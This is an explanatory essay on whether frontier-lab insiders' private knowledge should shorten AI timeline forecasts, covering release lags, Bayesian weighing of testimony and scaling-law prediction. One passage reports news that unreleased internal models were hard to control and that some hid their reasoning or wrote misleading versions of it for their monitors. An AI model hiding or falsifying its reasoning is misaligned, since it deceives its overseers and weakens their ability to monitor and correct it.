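# What AI lab insiders know that outsiders do not, and what it implies for AI timelines

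## The argument from insider knowledge, and the background it needs

Frontier labs are the companies that train the artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff work with information that the companies keep from the public, and many of them expect AI to match people at most intellectual work within a few years. University researchers have tended to expect this later, and Fortune (2025) described the difference between academics and industry leaders as a stark gulf. Insiders may expect it sooner because of the private information they have seen. It may also be because people who expect rapid progress are the ones who apply for such jobs, or because a company that is raising money gains from optimism.

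An insider is a current employee or executive of a frontier lab with access to its non-public technical information. Everyone else is an outsider, including researchers who hear a lot of gossip from friends in the labs.

### What a timeline forecasts

A person's AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level. People often quote only one number from it, usually the median (the date by which they give even odds), which leaves out the spread. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, gives a full but rough distribution. Absent a major pause, it puts about 40% on AI with transformative effects in the next few years, 30% on a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% on everything else. It notes that these figures can shift by 25 points depending on the day.

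The level of AI capability a forecast refers to matters as much as its date. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, but definitions differ enough that the choice could shift a forecast by years. 80,000 Hours requires a system better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks, while The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* requires only that it outperform them on most. Automated AI research is a narrower concept, meaning AI systems developing better AI with little or no human help. When such a system designs and builds its own successor, and the successor does the same, this is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

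A system could automate AI research and still fall short of AGI. Much of the research consists of writing code and running experiments, and a computer can check a good part of the result. Many other jobs involve vague goals and depend on context that nobody has written down.

Forecasters disagree about how far apart the two dates are. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that 80,000 Hours cites, expects an "automated coder" around 2027–2030 and AI better than experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years after that. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, cited an older survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of automating complex knowledge work such as AI research by 2060, and even odds of automating all labour only in the 2100s. The comparison is loose because all labour includes physical work, and the survey's dates are out of date because 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking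 AGI timelines* found that every group of experts it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years. But a gap of one to three years and a gap of forty or more reflect different beliefs about what happens once AI can do AI research. Those who expect a short gap think automated researchers will speed up the work that produces the next system, and 80,000 Hours thinks such a loop could fit three to five years of progress into less than one.

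Public statements by lab leaders often blur these distinctions. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, a claim about method with no date. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said a year later that AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential trend continued. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a range of three to five years in January 2025, and in June 2026 he still thought AGI was a few years away. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, which is more precise than these statements but is a research target rather than a forecast of AGI.

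### How a lab makes a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers feed trillions of pieces of data, mostly text, to a neural network made of billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters). The network predicts a missing piece of text, software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats. The size of the error is called the loss, or log-perplexity. Loss falls in a regular pattern as developers use more compute (calculations) for training, and a curve fitted to that pattern is called a scaling law. According to 80,000 Hours, the compute used to train AI models has grown more than fourfold a year.

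After pretraining, a model can continue text fluently, but its output is often not useful. Reinforcement learning partly fixes this. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Human raters can supply the scores, which is how chatbots became helpful. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answers instead, and from 2024 labs used such checks to train models that reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and, according to 80,000 Hours, now uses most of it.

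Staff evaluate the model during and after training. They measure it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and test it for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. Employees also use the model internally for their own code and experiments, sometimes while testing continues. Release, if it happens, comes last. The company makes the model available to the public or to chosen customers, usually with a document of test results.

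The time between these stages varies a lot. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck recalls that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Anthropic published test results for its model Mythos one month after it began using the model internally, but held back the model itself.

### Four kinds of private knowledge

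Each stage produces information that the public gets late or never. Staff can try an unreleased model on their own problems and see its scores. They also see scaling experiments, in which a lab fits curves to a series of smaller training runs to predict the results of a larger one. Buck's example is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between model size and training data. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew about them before DeepMind published them, and he thinks they would have helped outsiders predict progress.

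A company's compute plans cover the chips and data centres it has ordered and how it means to divide them among training, experiments and paying customers. Its research results show which methods worked and which failed. For example, OpenAI was at first secretive about reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning, a method that turned out to matter a great deal. Buck also suspects that OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up one form of reinforcement learning, on tasks with many steps, would not be enough for massive gains.

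METR, an outside non-profit that measures AI capabilities, has now examined much of this material at one company. It spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the summary of what Anthropic provided: benchmark scores for internal models, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute, staff surveys, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. The summary does not mention chips ordered but not yet delivered.

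Buck ranks private knowledge differently, with safety methods first, then model capabilities, then algorithms. But he ranks it by how much it would help him make AI go well, and a fact that is useless for that purpose can still change a timeline estimate.

### The premises

Thezvi makes the case for listening to insiders in its bluntest form. People with access to the secret information, he writes, were already shouting that it made timelines short, so outsiders should have taken this as the standard reaction to seeing it. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

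1. Insiders hold information that outsiders lack.
2. That information bears on the questions that decide timelines.
3. Insiders' beliefs follow from the information, and not from whom the labs hired or what colleagues think.
4. What insiders say matches what they believe.

Therefore outsiders who hear insiders forecast an early date should shorten their own timelines.

Premise 1 is the easiest to support. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most research happens inside frontier labs, which makes it difficult for outsiders to judge the rate of progress. He has an interest in seeming well informed, but Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That reason makes sense only if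 the material is valuable and competitors do not already have it. Reports of powerful unreleased models, such as Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), also support the premise.

Even if premise 1 holds, insiders do not all know the same things. Employees see their own company's secrets but have to wait, like everyone else, to learn a rival's. Companies also keep projects secret from some of their own employees. Buck guesses that a technical employee has somewhat more than half of the information that the chief executive has and a well-connected outside researcher lacks.

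Whether inside information bears on timelines depends on the forecast. 80,000 Hours' strongest argument against AGI by 2030 is that AI will stay poor at long, ill-defined tasks, where answers can't be checked quickly. A lab may have internal results on that. Other obstacles on its list lie outside the labs, and an engineer at Anthropic has no special knowledge of them. These include how fast a single Dutch firm, ASML, can build the machines that print advanced chips, how much electricity the grid can supply, and whether governments intervene. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for automated AI research, which would begin inside the labs, than for AGI in general, and more plausible for the next year or two than for the 2030s.

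The main doubt about premise 3 is that lab staff may have been optimistic before they had inside access. Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Fortune that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to go and work at the companies pursuing them. If so, a poll of lab staff partly measures who applied, though their optimism could still be right, since a person can arrive with a belief and then find good evidence for it. A better test would compare what people thought before they joined with what they thought a year later. Buck has a little evidence of this kind on a neighbouring question, the risk of misaligned AI. Some employees he knows moderately changed their views on it after seeing how their companies train models, while others told him that the proprietary information was not a big update. A few acquaintances are weak evidence, but their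 answers describe whether access changed their views, which a forecast alone does not.

Premise 4 concerns candour. ETV Bharat noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it opened its data to METR. A company in that position has reason to appear close to a major breakthrough. An executive who wants to calm a regulator may instead have reason to understate progress. Ordinary employees have less at stake in any one remark, but confidentiality often prevents them from giving outsiders the facts that would justify their confidence.

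Each of the four holds to some degree, and an outsider needs a way to work out from those degrees how much to change their beliefs.

### What testimony is worth

Bayes' rule does this, and its odds form is the most convenient. Let H be a hypothesis, say that AI systems will automate AI research by the end of 2028, and let E be a piece of evidence, here that an insider predicts exactly this. Then:

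P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = ( P(H) / P(not H) ) × ( P(E | H) / P(E | not H) )

The left side gives the odds on H after hearing the evidence, and the first bracket on the right gives the odds before hearing it. The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose an outsider gives H a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that a lab's private data favour H in 80% of the cases where H is true and in 20% of those where it is false. If insiders report whatever the data indicate, a report favouring H has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. It raises the odds to 4 to 3, and the outsider's probability to 57%.

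Now suppose that half of all insiders would predict automation by 2028 whatever they saw, because they joined with that belief, absorbed it from colleagues or have shares to sell. The other half still base their predictions on the data. If H is true, the chance that a randomly chosen insider makes the prediction is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90%. If H is false, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. Insiders now make the prediction more often than before, but hearing it is weaker evidence for H.

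| Insiders who go by the data | Chance of the prediction if H is true | Chance if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 20% | 4 | 57% |
| Half | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 | 25% |

In the bottom row, the insiders' testimony gives the outsider no evidence, because they would have said the same thing had the facts been different. This is true even though they may have excellent data and all be sincere. Poor data can also weaken testimony. If insiders are perfectly open-minded but their data point the right way only 60% of the time, the ratio is again 1.5 (60/40), and at 50% it falls to 1. Failures of premises 1 and 2 weaken the link between the facts and what insiders see, while failures of premises 3 and 4 weaken the link between what they see and what they say.

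In the middle row, only the insiders who go by the data ever predict a later date, so such a prediction loses none of its strength as evidence. It is four times as likely if H is false (40% against 10%), and it lowers the outsider's probability for H from 25% to about 8%. When most people in a group lean one way regardless of the evidence, a member who leans the other way is more informative.

The rule also limits how far an outsider should shorten their timelines, because they can count a piece of evidence only once. Thezvi had already moved towards short timelines before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up. He made only minor changes afterwards, because he thought he had already inferred roughly what the data contained from the insiders' alarm, and he was surprised that others were surprised. But his inference works only if the alarm has a likelihood ratio well above 1,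 which means that lab staff would have been noticeably quieter if their internal results had been dull. Someone who thinks they would have sounded much the same could reasonably discount the alarm and then change their mind on reading METR's report.

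## Unreleased models and how far ahead insiders can see

An unreleased model is the easiest kind of private knowledge to measure, because we can calculate from two dates how long insiders had it to themselves. The release lag is the time from a model's completion, or its first use inside the lab, to the day outsiders can use it or read its test results. An employee who tries a model a month before the public hears of it is a month ahead, but only on that model.

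### Release lags from GPT-4 to late 2026

Buck Shlegeris gives the lags for GPT-4, o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. METR dated three later, unreleased Anthropic models, and The Indian Express published those dates with the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

| Model | Start of the lag | What outsiders got first | Length |
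|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | The model | About 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023, when the project behind it already existed | The model, in September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal deployment | Test results, in April 2026 | About 1 month |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | End of training, July 2026 | A short description, on 14 August | 2 to 6 weeks |
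| Anthropic's Model 3 | End of training, August–September 2026 | METR's report, on 5 November | 1 to 3 months |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | End of training, September–October 2026 | METR's report, on 5 November | Up to 2 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Unknown | News of a proof, on 8 September 2026 | Unknown |

These lags measure different things. GPT-4's seven-month lag starts from a raw pretrained model that OpenAI still had to turn into a product. The ten-month lag for o1 starts from a date by which a research project called Q* existed, and Buck gives no date for the finished model. Knowing either secret would still have helped a forecaster. Buck would have liked to know early that GPT-4 was qualitatively more intelligent than expected, and an outsider who knew in late 2023 what Q* could do might have anticipated the reasoning models that followed.

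The public saw Mythos' test results about two months before it could use a safer version of the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic gave a little over 40 organisations access to Mythos in April. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the safer version was released to the public in June.

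Anthropic chose to publish those scores. In April, Anthropic's Logan Graham estimated that other companies would release models of similar power in six to 18 months. If Anthropic had withheld the scores, outsiders might have had to wait for one of those models, and the lag could have grown from one month to a year.

Model 2 had a similar lag, but outsiders got much less to read. Anthropic described it on 14 August in a risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) refers to the "July 15th models", so the public was reading about the company as it was a month earlier. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out by itself. It also reports that Anthropic saw a "noticeable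 improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than between Opus 4.6 and Mythos. Forecasters can use this comparison between one step of progress and the previous one.

Anthropic also told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Because some unreleased models were never meant to be products, counting every unreleased model would exaggerate hidden progress. METR's list even includes an unreleased model from 2022.

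The start date of OpenAI's mathematics model is not public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September the company revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than its flagship Astra, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported cost of $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel, and describes the result as a solution to part of the problem. Outsiders know of one success and roughly what it cost. OpenAI's staff presumably also know how often the model failed and what it can do on an ordinary budget, and both matter more for timelines.

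In this small sample, outsiders now hear about new models sooner than they did in 2023 and 2024. But they often get only a description or a single result, and they cannot test the model themselves.

### What a lab job is worth in months

Release lags cover only one kind of private knowledge. Buck has tried to put a number on all of it by imagining a choice between a crystal ball that tells him everything he would know n months from now and a job at a frontier lab, with the private information that comes with it. He asks how large n would have to be for the two to be equally valuable, counting only what he would learn that helps him make AI go well. His median guess is 2.5 months. The lab employees he has asked gave a similar median, though he would like someone to run a proper survey.

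This does not mean that employees see 2.5 months into the future, because the crystal ball covers every company, while an employee sees one company in much more depth. An employee might know a training method that stays secret for a year and still be surprised by what a rival releases next week.

Buck has several reasons for such a low number. When he wrote, competition was making companies release most models soon after testing them, so staff saw new capabilities only slightly before the public did. Staff are also often surprised. The reaction to ChatGPT surprised the people who had worked on it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was much better than most people expected, including employees of American labs. Buck also doubts that the labs have many important technical secrets, because open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not far behind the labs' best, even though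 their developers have less compute and worse data. He concedes that this comparison makes the open developers' methods look better than they are, because they probably trained their models partly on the output of closed ones (a practice called distillation).

He also talks to lab researchers all the time and occasionally hears what sounds like an important leak, so his figure of 2.5 months is the gap between an employee and an unusually well-informed outsider. The gap must be wider for somebody who relies on newspapers and published papers.

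The estimate leaves out the help staff get from using the newest models in their research, because Buck counts only information. It also reflects his ranking of private knowledge, which puts safety methods first and algorithms last. A forecaster would need the algorithms much more than most of the safety methods, so an estimate made for timelines could be lower or higher than 2.5 months.

Commenters on Buck's post raised several things he had not counted. One argued that people learn more from running experiments at a lab, or from questioning those who ran them, than from reading the lab's secrets. Another wrote that people inside a lab work on an idea for years before the lab knows whether it works. Many of those ideas fail, but the commenter found them far more informative than what people post on Twitter. This is a serious objection for timelines, because someone who knows which ideas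 a lab is pursuing has information about models that may be years away, which release lags do not capture.

The same commenter believed that labs had kept many trade secrets from the public, but could not reconcile this with the small gap between the labs' models and open-weight ones. Perhaps distillation explains the small gap, or perhaps the secrets matter little. Another commenter disputed that the gap is small, arguing that open developers concentrate on coding and agentic tasks, where their models look best, and do less to keep test questions out of their training data. This commenter admitted to relying partly on a paper three or four years old, and agreed with Buck that labs lead mostly because they have more compute.

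Inside knowledge can also mislead. One commenter suggested that employees who are sure their company holds the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it, just as established firms have dismissed start-ups they knew about as irrelevant.

### Whether the lead is growing

Buck expected the employees' advantage to shrink for a while, as competition forced faster releases, and later to grow. If one company's AI sped up its research enough to put it solidly ahead, it would face less pressure to release models, and the gap between the models it used internally and the ones it sold would grow. There might also be less gossip. Each month of lead would matter more, because more would happen in it. He thought regulation put some pressure in the other direction. SB-53, a California law, requires companies to report every three months on the risks of models they use internally, but those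 reports go to a state emergency office.

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that a gap of this kind had opened at Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were arguing over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

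Buck predicted a similar gap, but he thought a company would hold models back because it was comfortably ahead. Mills instead describes two rivals that hesitate because they do not know how to control what they have built. Competition still pushes both to release, and some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. So the lag could shrink again quickly if safety methods improve or one company gives in. However, both companies indicated that the lag might last. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said the company may hold back "even when it costs us".

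Some of Mills' sources favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies and giving outsiders access through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. NDTV Profit reports that others in the debate consider even internal use risky. If the companies offered access only through such products, outsiders would see what a model had achieved but could not probe it themselves. Buck had the same worry about OpenAI's DeepResearch, whose users cannot quite tell what the underlying model is doing.

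Mills' report is hard to use as evidence about timelines. Its sources are anonymous, and alarmed employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. The report gives no scores or completion dates, and nobody can convert "far more powerful" into months without them. It does set an upper limit on the internal models' capabilities, since it states that they have yet to surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

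### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Outsiders can check one of the achievements that Mills attributes to an unreleased model. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mills writes that Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude. Alpöge's announcement did not name the version, as IBTimes Australia noted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, so the claim that it was unreleased rests on Mills's account.

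The evidence for the proof itself is much stronger. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the logic.

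Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes this as the closest anyone can come to confirmation for now, since the proof is too long for a person to read. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician quoted by ENTER.CO, thinks the proof is very likely correct but says no human understands it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

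Insiders were not very far ahead of the public on this result. Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks. *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* (Eisenstadt and Metz) reports that Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a Sunday night to ask about announcing it, and he published that Friday. A colleague who followed the work from the start would have had about six weeks' notice that it was under way, while one who heard only about the finished proof may have had a few days.

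The proof makes it more believable that Anthropic has a remarkable model, at least for mathematics. It is less clear how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge says he steered the research towards a promising approach and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Success in mathematics, where software can check the answers, also may not extend to research problems with vaguer goals.

### A higher level or a faster pace

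Even perfect knowledge of an unreleased model may not change a forecast, because outsiders already know that labs have better models than the ones on sale and can allow for this. The knowledge matters if the hidden model is better than outsiders would have guessed.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. Suppose the best public model has a horizon of 16 hours, and that the horizon keeps doubling every four months. Public models would then reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in about 28 months, since 2,000 hours is 125 times as long as 16, or just under seven doublings.

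Suppose that an insider sees the models that the public will get in 2.5 months. On trend, these models should have a horizon of 16 × 2^(2.5/4), or about 25 hours. If the insider sees 25 hours, the forecast stays at 28 months, so the insider has learned almost nothing about timelines from seeing the models early.

If the insider sees 40 hours instead, progress is about 2.8 months ahead of trend, because going from 16 to 40 takes 1.32 doublings, which would normally need 5.3 months but took 2.5. The effect on the forecast depends on the cause. If the lab found a single improvement and progress then returns to its old rate, the wait for 2,000 hours falls by 2.8 months, to about 25. If the lab has started to improve its models faster and keeps this up, the horizon now doubles every 1.9 months, and the wait falls to about 13 months.

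| Horizon the insider sees | How the insider explains it | Doubling time afterwards | Wait for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 hours | Progress is on trend | 4 months | 28 months |
| 40 hours | A single jump | 4 months | 25 months |
| 40 hours | A faster pace | 1.9 months | 13 months |
| 20 hours | A single delay | 4 months | 29 months |
| 20 hours | A slower pace | 7.8 months | 54 months |

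Private knowledge shortens timeline estimates most when it reveals a change in the pace of progress, and it can lengthen them just as much. An insider who saw a 20-hour result and took it as a sign of a lasting slowdown would nearly double their estimate of the time remaining.

A single model cannot show whether progress jumped once or has sped up. An insider who saw a model with a 40-hour horizon and gave the two explanations even odds would expect to wait about 19 months on average. The next model, 2.5 months later, would help a lot, because its horizon should be about 62 hours if there was a single jump and 100 hours if the pace has changed. Staff who see a series of internal models, or the loss from smaller training runs, can therefore notice a change of pace before outsiders do.

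Insiders also need to measure an unreleased model's time horizon reliably. If testing errors can easily turn a true 25 hours into 40, the insider has learned little. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A lab has more data than METR has on public models, but it still has to find tasks that are long and hard enough.

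The example also helps interpret the Axios report. If time horizons double every four months, an internal model four months newer than the public one should have twice its time horizon. Employees might well call it far more powerful even if progress had not sped up. Mills also writes that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at both companies. This is better evidence of faster progress because those researchers already knew the internal trend, though one result in one field may have shocked them.

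In 2026, thezvi writes, someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed, but METR's data on newer internal models made this hard to maintain. Anthropic's technical document for a public model, Haiku 5.5, had put the company's speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's figure was 1.9 because it included the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, contains both numbers, so the estimate hardly moved. The internal models were informative mainly because Anthropic had trained them after Mythos, when progress would have returned to its old pace if Mythos had been a single jump.

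## Predicting the next model from internal scaling experiments

Scaling experiments let a lab estimate the quality of a model it has not trained yet. A large training run occupies a lab's chips for months, so developers want to know roughly what they will get before they start. They can forecast the model's loss well, but timelines depend mostly on what the model will be able to do, which is much harder to predict from the loss.

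### From small runs to a forecast

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to compute loss. The model gets the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the model's overall loss is the average across all the tokens in a test text. A model that gave each correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave each a 100% chance would have a loss of zero.

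No model can get to zero on real text, because nobody could know from "I really like" whether the writer prefers chocolate or cheese. Loss therefore has a floor, and extra compute can only shrink the part above it. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the fall in loss as a power law in model size, data and compute. For compute, with the floor included, the law is:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

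L is the loss, C the compute and E the floor, while A and α are positive numbers that depend on the training method. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining gap between the loss and the floor.

A lab trains several small models with the method it plans to use for the large one. It tests them all on the same text, which it kept out of training, and finds the values of E, A and α that best fit the results. It then puts the compute of the planned run into the formula.

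In an invented example, three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 1.40, 1.20 and 1.05. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.15, which is three-quarters as much. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by three-quarters as much as the one before, the loss approaches 0.60. The fitted law is L = 0.60 + 0.80 × C^(−0.125), which gives a loss of 0.79 for a planned run of 100,000 units.

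The lab then needs a second curve to turn this loss into a test score. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so forecasters often use an S-shaped curve fitted to older models. Suppose that on some programming test the score is 1 / (1 + e^((L − 0.85)/0.05)), which gives 50% at a loss of 0.85. The forecast score is then 77%. But a small error in the third run changes it a lot:

| Measured loss of the third run | Estimated floor | Forecast loss of the large run | Forecast score |
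|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.728 | 92% |
| 1.05 | 0.60 | 0.790 | 77% |
| 1.06 | 0.73 | 0.845 | 52% |

A fourth run, with 1,000 units of compute, would help choose between these rows, which imply losses of about 0.91, 0.94 and 0.96 for that run. Unlike a lab, an outsider usually can't afford many such runs.

Small runs can also be misleading when a method's benefit changes with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 calculations but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A lab that tried it only on small models might discard it.

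The same curves let a lab measure its own research progress. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 calculations, and its 2025 scaling curve implies that the old methods would have needed 10^26 to do as well, so the new methods are about three times as efficient. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold efficiency gains per year come from calculations like this. Outsiders can't repeat these calculations without last year's curve.

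### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes a real test of the method. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, it predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code with high accuracy.

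OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems whose answers software can check, using models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The predictions were fairly accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

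The method failed on a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on the task than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

OpenAI made this forecast under favourable conditions. It chose the test, knew the answers could be checked and had scores from smaller models that could already solve some of the problems. It also published GPT-4's results on professional exams, but no advance predictions of them.

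### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that part of the difficulty comes from how people score tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time gives a correct answer about 3% of the time (0.7^10). At 80% per token, it succeeds about 11% of the time, and at 90%, about 35%. The model improves steadily, but on the test it seems to acquire the ability suddenly. A lab can avoid some of these surprises by tracking partial credit.

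*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) explains why partial credit is not enough to make multiple-choice scores predictable. Say a model gives the right option a probability of 30%. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 25%, 25% and 20%, but incorrectly if one of them gets 40%. Loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, so a forecaster also has to predict how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong ones.

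Some forecasts of this kind have worked. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta used small training runs to predict how much probability the largest model would give to correct answers on a set of school science questions, then converted this into a score with the help of older models. The forecast covered a ten-thousandfold increase in compute and was slightly too low. However, successful forecasts may be published more often than failed ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

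Outsiders can make some of these forecasts without training anything. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared about a hundred public models and found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences in their benchmark scores. They could use weaker models to predict how stronger ones, including GPT-4, would do on some more complex tasks. This reduces the insiders' advantage on familiar benchmarks, though a lab can add its unreleased models to the same calculation. Neither insiders nor outsiders can use this method to predict an ability that nobody has written a test for.

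### Returns to reinforcement learning

All of this concerns pretraining, but most training compute now goes to reinforcement learning, and there is much less public evidence on how to predict its returns. When OpenAI released o1, it showed that scores on a mathematics test rose by roughly the same amount each time compute was multiplied by the same factor. The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely's objection that each equal gain in score would then require several times as much compute as the last.

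*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, is the most systematic public study of how reinforcement learning scales, and used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that the success rate in a stable training run follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling as compute increases. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it faster. In their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and correctly predicted performance at 100,000.

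That is a twofold extrapolation, compared with a ten-thousandfold one for GPT-4's loss, and it concerns problems similar to those the model was practising on. A lab can use such a curve to decide whether to continue a run it has started. The lab learns much less from it about whether practice on programming will make a model better at choosing research projects, which anyone forecasting automated AI research needs to know.

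### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that charts the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Labs had mostly kept such measurements secret. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed snapshot of company code that it holds out of training. Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each limit only after reaching a specific goal in understanding and monitoring their models.

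A log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model assigns the correct next token a geometric mean probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
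| A future model | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

The last row is Pachocki's forecast, extrapolated from recent progress. He expects "further transformative capabilities" in that window, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also stresses that nobody could predict the levels at which the earlier abilities would appear.

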